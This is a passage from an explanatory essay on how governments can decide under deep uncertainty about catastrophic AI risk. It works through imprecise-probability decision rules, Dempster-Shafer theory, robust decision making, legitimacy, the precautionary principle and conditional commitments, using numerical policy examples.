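Keeping a set of probabilities also preserves agreements between experts that averaging loses. Suppose two experts agree that an AI-assisted epidemic and an AI-assisted blackout are independent events. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The average probability of both events happening is then (1/9 + 4/9)/2, or about 28%. But the average probability of each event is 50%, so independence would require 25%. The events are therefore correlated under the averaged probabilities, even though both experts consider them independent.

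### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga accepts that evidence is often too vague to suggest any particular probability. He argues that a perfectly rational person must still have one, because there is no good account of how someone with a range of probabilities should act.

Suppose her probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets in quick succession, and that her opinion about the rain won't change between them.

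| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Anyone with a precise probability takes at least one bet, because A is worth taking below 60% and B is worth taking above 40%. But a person with the range can find reasons to refuse each bet, so she may end up with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

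Elga considers several ways to rule this out and rejects them all. The bettor could bet as though her probability were the midpoint, 45%. But then she must value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is as falsely precise as the single probability she wanted to avoid. She could narrow her range to 60–80% after refusing A, but refusing a bet is no more evidence of rain than putting on a raincoat. Or she could refuse A with a plan to accept B. But when B arrives, its payoffs are the same as if nobody had offered her A, so if money is all she cares about, it is hard to see why she should have to follow the plan.

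Some defenders of ranges, including the philosopher Isaac Levi, have held that refusing both bets can be rational. Others think a person with a range can do better. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that such a person can make reasonable sequences of choices.

One way to do so is to look ahead. Suppose she always prefers the option whose worst expected gain is highest. If she refuses A, she will later refuse B too, since B alone could have an expected loss of $7.50, and end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because together they guarantee $5. Knowing this, she accepts A and gets the $5 without changing her opinion or binding herself to a plan.

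Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, answers Elga by treating an imprecise probability as vague, much as "tall" is vague. Whichever precise figure replaces the vague one, at least one of the two bets, A and B, is worth taking. It can therefore be definitely wrong to refuse both, even though neither refusal is definitely wrong on its own.

The argument is therefore a good objection to judging each choice in isolation, but a weaker one to using a range of probabilities. Governments often do judge choices in isolation. Suppose one ministry is considering a subsidy that gains $15 billion if AI turns out to be safe and loses $10 billion if it doesn't, and another is considering a defence programme that loses $10 billion if AI turns out to be safe and gains $15 billion if it doesn't. If each ministry rejects its proposal as too uncertain, the country gives up the $5 billion it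 would have gained in either case by doing both.

### Three rules for the three options

Suppose the government in the three-option example accepts a range from 0.01% to 25%, the lowest and highest answers from the five-expert panel. Expected total costs, in trillions of dollars, are:

| Option | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.03 | 85.0 | 23.5 |
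| Safety programme | 0.05 | 76.5 | 15.0 |
| Restriction | 2.02 | 61.5 | 2.0 |

The most permissive rule is admissibility, which is part of Levi's theory. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in the range. The range extends below the lower threshold of 0.059% and above the upper threshold of 2.9%, so each option is best at some probability in the range and the rule excludes none of them.

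Admissibility rules out more options when the range is narrower. A range of 0.1% to 25% rules out doing nothing, and a range of 0.1% to 2% leaves only the programme. But a range wide enough to include every serious opinion about AI will often permit every policy that anyone has seriously proposed. Making one option slightly cheaper doesn't narrow the choice either. If the programme cost $19 billion instead of $20 billion, all three options would still be admissible.

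Under maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst expected utility is highest. This reproduces Ellsberg's pattern, because the worst chance of winning is higher for bet 1 than for bet 2 (1/3 against 0) and higher for bet 4 than for bet 3 (2/3 against 1/3). In the policy example, the worst expected utilities, in trillions of dollars, are −85 for doing nothing, −76.5 for the programme and −61.5 for the restriction, so under this rule the government should impose the restriction.

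Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one available at the same probability. If the risk is 25%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $85 trillion and the best option has one of $61.5 trillion, so the regret is $23.5 trillion. The restriction's largest regret is about $2 trillion, at the other end of the range. This is the smallest maximum regret of the three options, so the restriction is also the choice under this rule.

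### How the extreme estimate decides

Both cautious rules lead to the restriction because someone on the panel gave an estimate of 25%. All three options have lower expected utility when the risk is higher, so maxmin is the same as maximizing expected utility with a probability of 25%. The number of experts who gave lower estimates doesn't matter. If a thousand experts said 0.5% and one said 3%, maxmin would still lead to the restriction.

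Minimax regret is a little less sensitive to the top of the range, because it also counts the money wasted if the risk is low. With the bottom of the range at 0.01%, it selects the restriction only if the top is above about 5.8%. For a range from 0.01% to 5%, it would select the programme, while maxmin would select the restriction.

Some rules combine the worst case with another value in the range. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, the government would act as though the risk were 12.5%, and would again impose the restriction. Ellsberg proposed averaging the worst case with the person's best estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more confident she is in it. Suppose the government's best estimate is 1%. If it is 90% confident in that estimate, the average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25%, or 3.4%, which still leads to the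 restriction. The government would have to be more than 92% confident in its estimate to choose the programme.

The analyst also has to decide which inputs may vary. So far, only the risk has varied. Suppose the restriction might raise the risk by 10% instead of lowering it by 30%. If the risk is 25%, the restriction's expected cost could then reach $95.5 trillion, which is worse than doing nothing. Its largest regret rises to $19 trillion, above the programme's $15 trillion. Under both rules, the analyst would now choose the programme.

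But the programme could backfire too, perhaps by making people overconfident. If the analyst allows for the possibility that it raises the risk by just 1%, the two rules come apart:

| What the analyst allows to vary | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | Restriction | Restriction |
| Also, the restriction may raise the risk by 10% | Programme | Programme |
| Also, the programme may raise the risk by 1% | Nothing new | Restriction |

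In the last row, the programme's worst case costs $85.9 trillion, slightly more than the $85 trillion for doing nothing. Neither rule depends on how likely a backfire is, so a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a 50% chance if the analyst includes it.

The last row also shows a known fault of minimax regret, which is that removing one option can change the ranking of two others. With all three options available, doing nothing has a smaller maximum regret than the programme ($23.5 trillion compared with $24.4 trillion). If the restriction were unavailable, the programme would have the smaller maximum regret.

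A government that adopts one of these rules to avoid relying on a doubtful probability therefore has to rely on judgements about which estimate is the highest worth including and which policies might backfire. People who want a particular result can get it by arguing about the edges of the range, where there is the least evidence.

### The smooth ambiguity model

An extreme estimate would matter less if the government could give it a low weight. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a rule that does this. The decision-maker considers several possible probabilities, gives each one a weight, and ranks options by

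$$V = \sum_i \mu_i\,\varphi(EU_i)$$

where *EU<sub>i</sub>* is the option's expected utility if the *i*th probability is right, μ<sub>i</sub> is how likely she thinks that is, and φ is a function that expresses her attitude to not knowing the probability. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with the weighted mean of the probabilities. If φ curves downwards, bad cases count for more than their weights. As the curvature grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin.

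Suppose the government gives a 95% weight to a risk of 1% and a 5% weight to a risk of 25%. For a curved φ, take minus the square of the expected cost. The last column turns the result back into dollars, as the known cost that would be equally bad. All figures are in trillions:

| Option | Cost at 1% | Cost at 25% | Straight φ | Curved φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3.4 | 85.0 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
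| Safety programme | 3.1 | 76.5 | **6.8** | 17.4 |
| Restriction | 4.4 | 61.5 | 7.2 | **14.4** |

The weighted mean risk is 2.2%, so a government that maximises ordinary expected utility would choose the programme. A government that dislikes uncertainty about the probability would impose the restriction instead.

The choice now depends on the weight given to the 25% estimate. The restriction becomes the best option when that weight exceeds 8% with the straight φ, or about 0.5% with the curved one. Under maxmin, any weight above zero would be enough.

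Klibanoff and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model separates a person's beliefs from her dislike of uncertainty about the probabilities. In policy, experts could then supply the possible probabilities, and the public or its representatives could supply φ. The economist Larry Epstein disputed the separation with new thought experiments in 2010, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that they pose no difficulty for the model.

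For AI risk, the larger problem is justifying the weights μ. A government that gives the 25% estimate a 5% chance of being right has already reduced its range to a single probability, 2.2%. If it adopted a range because no precise figure seemed justified, it has no better justification for the 5%. The model is most useful to a government that is willing to state such weights but wants to be more cautious than expected utility allows. That government would also have to choose φ, for which there is no standard curve.

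### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's brief on AI risk suggests asking experts for the "belief" and "plausibility" of a catastrophe instead of its probability. These terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance, and it would close if you saw the other three sides.

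An expert's opinion about AI then becomes a "confidence triplet" [*C*, *N*, *I*]. *C* is her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is her certainty that it won't, and *I* is her ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is *C* and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. Lohn calculates the probability of a catastrophe as *C*/(*C* + *N*).

Experts who give very different probabilities may agree about part of the evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, the median probability was about 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. Lohn shows that these figures could come from the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both sides would then have the same tiny Belief in a catastrophe and would differ only in how much evidence they saw against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants, but a survey could check it by also asking how certain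 respondents are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't.

Combining experts is harder. Take Lohn's two independent experts again, who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Suppose first that both are certain about the rest, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies the parts together:

- Both point to a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
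- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the contradictory 0.29 as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule throws it out and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, with no ignorance left. The results change if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% stand for ignorance, or if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of her triplet to ignorance. (The brief's appendix contains a few misprints, but recalculating confirms its results.)

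| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Under Dempster's rule, trusting the experts less raises the Belief in a catastrophe from 4.2% to 7.8%, because most of their evidence was against a catastrophe and discounting them removes much of it.

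These choices would matter even more with lower estimates. The XPT medians were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. If these are treated as the answers of two independent experts, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.012% when the rest of each expert's probability is assigned to the outcome not happening, and 3.4% when the rest is treated as ignorance. A government that used Belief as its probability in the three-option example would do nothing in the first case and impose the restriction in the second.

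Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example of a strange result. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Both rules also assume independent evidence, which AI experts who have read the same papers don't have.

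Lohn's formula for probability has a flaw too. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and enormous ignorance might have the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999]. The formula then gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.001/0.001, or 100%.

The brief doesn't explain how to choose a policy from Belief and Plausibility, and Lohn warns that they aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability. When they are, they form a range, and the government must still choose a rule for deciding with ranges. Lohn expects that great ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and so motivate more aggressive policies. But a Plausibility near 100% may only mean that nobody has evidence against the catastrophe, which would also be true of many invented dangers.

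### New evidence and wide ranges

More evidence can make a range of probabilities much wider in percentage points. The failed safety test from the pooling example multiplies every expert's odds by ten, so a range of 0.01% to 25% becomes 0.1% to 77%. The new range is still useful, because the programme is better than doing nothing even at 0.1%, so doing nothing is no longer admissible.

If the range starts as everything between 0% and 100%, no such result can narrow it. Multiplying the odds by ten raises every probability in the range, but the new probabilities fill the same range. A government that begins by claiming to know nothing about the risk will therefore learn nothing about it from the test, or from any number of others like it. It has to exclude some probabilities at the start if it wants to learn from evidence.

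### Confidence and stakes

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described a woman who is asked to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first are evenly matched, and she knows nothing about those in the second. In the third, she knows one player is far better than the other, but not which one. She gives every player a 50% chance of winning, but what she knows about each match differs in ways that could affect how she bets.

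*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, 2018) distinguishes three things people may mean by confidence in a probability: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate could change with new information. In an experiment with national security professionals, each affected how participants judged high-stakes decisions.

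Confidence in the last sense matters most for deciding when to act. Suppose two experts both put the risk of a catastrophe at 3%. One expects next year's safety tests to move her estimate to either 0.5% or 5.5%, and the other doesn't expect them to change hers at all. Only the first has a reason to delay an expensive restriction until the results arrive. A survey that collected only the two probabilities would not record this difference.

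Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed applying maxmin only to probabilities that are reliable enough to take seriously. The economist Brian Hill, in *Confidence and Decision* (2013), and the philosopher Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), develop a related idea, in which decisions with higher stakes require more confidence. The decision-maker has several probability ranges, one inside another. She is only moderately confident that the truth lies in the narrowest and very confident that it lies in the widest. She uses a wider range when more is at stake.

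| Confidence | Range | Best option under maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% to 2% | Programme |
| Medium | 0.1% to 5% | Restriction |
| High | 0.01% to 25% | Restriction |

This approach fits how sensible people behave. A ministry deciding whether to spend $5 million on a study can rely on a rough estimate, and nobody would ask it to consider every dissenting expert first. The approach also prevents an extreme estimate from deciding every question.

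For a catastrophe, though, the stakes are about as high as they can be, so under the proposal the government would again use the widest range, where the extreme estimates matter most. The government must also decide which choice requires the extra confidence. With maxmin, higher stakes favour the restriction, because a wider range includes higher risks. But if the government may impose a $2 trillion restriction only when it is better than the programme at every probability in the range, a wider range makes the restriction harder to justify, because it includes lower risks too. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom would lead towards this second rule. With the widest range, a government using maxmin would impose the restriction and a government using the second rule would reject it, though both demand more confidence when the stakes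 are higher.

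## Choosing policies that hold up across estimates

The rules for deciding with a range of probabilities all select from a fixed set of options. In the three-option example, the government can do nothing new, run the safety programme or impose the restriction. But if each option turns out badly under some estimate of the risk, the government can also find out why and design a policy that turns out badly under fewer estimates.

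Robust decision making is a method for choosing policies that hold up under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that planners stop trying to predict the long-term future and look for actions today that would serve them well in a vast range of futures.

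### How robust decision making works

Planners begin by listing their goals, their options and everything they are unsure about. They then use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own set of assumptions. Next, they look for the conditions that separate the futures where an option fails from those where it succeeds. Finally, they weigh the options' weaknesses against their costs, revise the options and run the analysis again.

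*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California looked for a plan that would hold up across different estimates. The agency's existing 25-year plan, written in 2005, left out climate change. Researchers at RAND tested it in 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Of the six factors the researchers varied, three did little harm individually but together caused the failures: much less rain, less of that rain reaching the underground reserves, and a larger climate effect than expected on imported water.

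The researchers then tested a version of the plan that kept the same first steps but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. It failed in about 30 futures. The agency eventually chose a plan that also expanded water recycling and storage early, and that plan failed in 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from monitoring and adjusting rather than from building more at the start.

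The method can also show that a disputed conclusion depends on one assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs and found that the guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption about those payments. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and his co-authors helped develop the method, so they are not neutral judges of its success, but anyone can check whether it was realistic to assume that uninsured owners would get nothing.

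### The three options in twenty futures

A small version of the analysis is possible by hand, using the five experts' estimates of the risk (0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 25%). In this version, the safety programme removes either 1% or 10% of the risk, and the restriction either removes 30% of it or raises it by 10%, which gives 20 possible futures. An option fails in a future if its expected total cost is more than $500 billion above that of the best option in that future.

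| Option | Failures at 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% (12 futures) | Failures at 5% or 25% (8 futures) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Safety programme | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Restriction | 12 | 4 | 16 |

In all four futures where the programme fails, the risk is at least 5% and the restriction would have worked. This suggests a fourth option, which is to run the programme, spend another $50 billion preparing the restriction, and impose it after one year if evidence shows that the risk is at least 5% and that the restriction would lower it. If risks and costs are spread evenly over ten years and the evidence is always right, this policy fails in only two futures, both with a 25% risk, where waiting a year costs at least $1.5 trillion.

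The trigger has to require both that the risk is high and that the restriction would work. If the government imposed the restriction whenever the risk was high, the new policy would fail in six futures, two more than the programme alone. Tests of AI systems can provide evidence about danger, but they can't show whether developers would move to a less careful country.

Robust decision making does not fully avoid probabilities, because counting failures gives every future equal weight. If the analyst had left out the three lowest estimates, the programme and the restriction would each fail in four of eight futures, and the programme would no longer look better. The count also treats a failure that costs $600 billion the same as one that costs $20 trillion. Robust decision making is therefore mainly useful for finding out why a policy fails, which doesn't depend on how many futures of each kind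 the analyst includes.

### Applications to AI

The closest application to AI so far is a pilot study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). It criticizes governments' usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The UK's national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

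The researchers collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios they found most likely, they set three either-or features for each class, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. They also listed 65 things a government might need to do in a crisis, such as shutting down a deployed AI system. For each, they asked whether it would help in a given scenario, whether the government could do it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do to others.

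They then ranked the abilities under several decision rules. One rule was based on whether an ability helped in most scenarios without doing serious harm, and another was based only on the worst scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted an ability only in scenarios where it would change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions would do so in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed AI system.

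If such rankings held up, a government could start preparing before anyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe or on how cautious to be. But the researchers did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 abilities with at most two ratings each, and present the results as an illustration. They also acknowledge that even without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older American national planning list involved terrorism, and the resulting list of government abilities favoured that threat.

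The study concerns how to respond to a crisis, so it can't settle whether to restrict AI development beforehand. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, address that question more directly by sorting policies by whether their value depends on when very capable AI arrives. (Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed and checked it.) Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are useful whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon.

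Two other RAND publications take a similar approach. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and that keep future options open. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used a crisis exercise to identify abilities the US government should develop, including early warning of biological threats. All of these publications share the aim of robust decision making, but none reports the many model runs that method calls for, and they rely instead on their authors' judgement about which policies are robust.

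### Helpful if the risk is negligible, adequate if it is high

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar recommendation because they distrust probability estimates. They think governments should adopt policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do more good than harm even if the existential risk is negligible. Testing AI systems could meet this standard because it also reveals ordinary security flaws.

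The standard is stricter than it sounds, because if there is no risk of catastrophe, the $20 billion safety programme has to pay for itself by preventing smaller incidents. If the programme prevents a tenth of those incidents, they would have to cost at least $200 billion over the decade without it. The version that also prepares a restriction costs $70 billion, so the incidents would have to cost at least $700 billion. A government that applied the standard strictly would reject even cheap insurance against a catastrophe unless the insurance had other benefits.

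A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked whether policies shouldn't also help on balance if the risk is high. The objection is fair and can be taken further, because a policy may help and still be inadequate. If the risk is 25% and the programme removes a tenth of it, the programme prevents an expected loss of $8.5 trillion, but its expected total cost is still $15 trillion higher than that of a restriction that works. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does call for policies that suit a range of estimates, but it doesn't specify how well a policy must perform if the risk is high.

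A government can test its policies at the lowest and highest risk estimates. If there is no risk, the policy that includes preparing a restriction wastes at most $70 billion. If the risk is 25%, the programme removes a tenth of it, and the restriction works, the policy's expected cost is at most about $1.6 trillion more than the best option's. This policy is not the best in either case, but the most it can lose relative to the best option is much less than for doing nothing or restricting AI at once.

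### What a state must be able to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions on grounds of legitimacy. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecaster's probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply the explanation. Citing an expert estimate of 5% is not enough if the experts have no data or tested theory behind it. The explanation matters even more when a few people bear most of the burden. A ban on openly released AI models would mainly hurt the people and companies that use them, and they might not accept that sacrifice to avoid a speculative danger.

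The argument holds even if the estimates are right. If the true risk were 5% but a government couldn't show why, it would have no justification to offer those it restricted.

The main reply is that inaction also exposes people to something they may reasonably reject. If a company builds a dangerous AI system, its neighbours bear some of the risk without having agreed to it, and a government that allows this has made a choice. The belief that the risk is negligible is also controversial, so if the state could never act on a controversial belief about AI, it would have no grounds for either allowing the system or banning it.

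Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this deadlock by putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Many people share that view, and a harm the state inflicts does differ from one it fails to prevent. But states also limit what people may do to each other. They stop drunk drivers before an accident, for example, although there they have evidence from many past accidents. The disagreement is about how much evidence a state needs before it can stop someone from imposing an unproven risk on others.

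The legitimacy argument is therefore strong against a $2 trillion restriction supported only by a survey median. It is much weaker against a duty to test AI systems or report accidents, because such duties cost less and a government can explain them without citing any probability of extinction. With robust decision making, officials can also say that a policy performs tolerably whether the risk is 0.01% or 25%, and a citizen can accept that reason without accepting either figure.

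### The precautionary principle and Circular A-4

The precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. Most versions call for strong action against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. Phillips-Robins (2022) compares the principle with cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* and argues that US agencies should use cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

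One of his objections is that the precautionary principle applies however unlikely the harm is. He imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a hidden fault that would harm millions. A regulator who looks only at the worst case must reject the drug. If the drug would save 5,000 lives and the fault would kill 2 million people (both figures are invented), the expected loss from the fault is only 20 lives, so rejecting the drug is a serious mistake.

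The principle is also no help when there is danger on both sides. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it, and AI might cure diseases or destroy humanity. Supporters can limit the principle to threats above some level of plausibility, but Phillips-Robins replies that setting the level requires probabilities, and that an agency that has them might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis.

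He adds that looking at the worst case is useless for a threat such as a pandemic, since it remains possible under every policy. This objection applies to a rule that compares worst outcomes, but not to maxmin expected utility, which compares expected results and did select one of the three options.

Defenders of the precautionary principle can answer that no usable probabilities exist. Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who think it misleading to describe catastrophes in terms of probabilities and would "talk only in terms of stories". He replies that policymakers can't avoid a bet, just as a pedestrian must either cross or wait. But a pedestrian can judge the danger small enough to cross without having a number in mind, so the need to bet doesn't mean that an agency can justify a precise figure.

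Phillips-Robins partly accepts this. He wants agencies to accompany the numbers with a reasoned argument in words, especially when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. This would meet some of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for explanation. He wants the same explanation when agencies do nothing, and he doesn't want them to ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary cut-off.

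He proposed amending Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on how federal agencies should analyse regulations. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, the Biden administration later updated the circular substantially under a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. In January 2025 another Trump order, Executive Order 14192, directed the budget office to withdraw the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one.

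The choice of version matters for slow-acting safety policies. Under the 2003 text, agencies discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, whereas the 2023 text used 2% for the first few decades. A benefit of $1 billion in 30 years is worth $552 million today at 2% but only $131 million at 7%. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% can therefore reduce a policy's value about as much as dividing the experts' estimate of the risk by four.

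### Thresholds and conditional commitments

A government can also decide now what it will do later if the danger becomes clearer. One way is to set a risk threshold, the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that AI developers should adopt the kind of quantified risk modelling that helped make nuclear power and aviation safer. But engineers can calculate much of a reactor's risk from records of how often its parts fail. No such records exist for an AI takeover, so experts' judgement would largely determine whether a developer had stayed below the threshold.

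A conditional or "if-then" commitment depends on something people can observe instead of a probability, so nobody has to forecast when it will happen. The "if" is usually a dangerous capability that an AI system shows in a test, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The "then" is a measure agreed in advance, such as tighter security or a halt to the system's release.

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on such a commitment. Suppose one official puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 1%. The restriction is best only above 2.9%, so both prefer the safety programme. If an AI system then fails a test, and they agree that this result is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not, their estimates rise to 1% and 9.2%, and they disagree about the policy. If the result is fifty times more likely, their estimates rise to 4.8% and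 34%, and both should want the restriction. They could commit today to imposing the restriction after such a result, without settling their original disagreement. They would still have to agree on how strong the evidence is, and such judgements have no track record either.

A policy can include commitments to loosen it as well as to tighten it. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. Similarly, an AI restriction could end after three years unless new tests justified renewing it, which would limit the loss if the original fear was mistaken.

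The triggers are hard to agree on and enforce. Mengesha and his co-authors report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a developer has crossed one. A company that stops also falls behind rivals that continue. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, therefore makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals adopt safety measures that others can verify.

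Sarma and his co-authors doubt that governments should make the response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and his co-authors would rather have governments hold a review when AI systems reach certain milestones, for example when they can complete software projects that take several weeks, or when they do more than half of AI research. A review lets officials allow for circumstances nobody foresaw, but it also lets them explain the warning away.

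The trigger can also be an incident. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, both require AI developers to report serious incidents. As Mengesha and colleagues describe them, these duties depend on an event and the condition in Anthropic's policy depends on what its competitors do, so neither depends on a survey probability. A company can't dismiss an incident as a guess, though it can dispute whether the incident was serious.

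Reports are useful only if a government can act on them. In the pilot study, the researchers judged that all but one of the 13 abilities they rated would need preparation before a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) had already recommended giving policymakers the resources to act early and to expand or adjust their measures as conditions change, because they have to regulate AI with too little information and under deep uncertainty. Acting early matters most for the largest dangers, because the first incident serious enough to trigger a response could already be the catastrophe.
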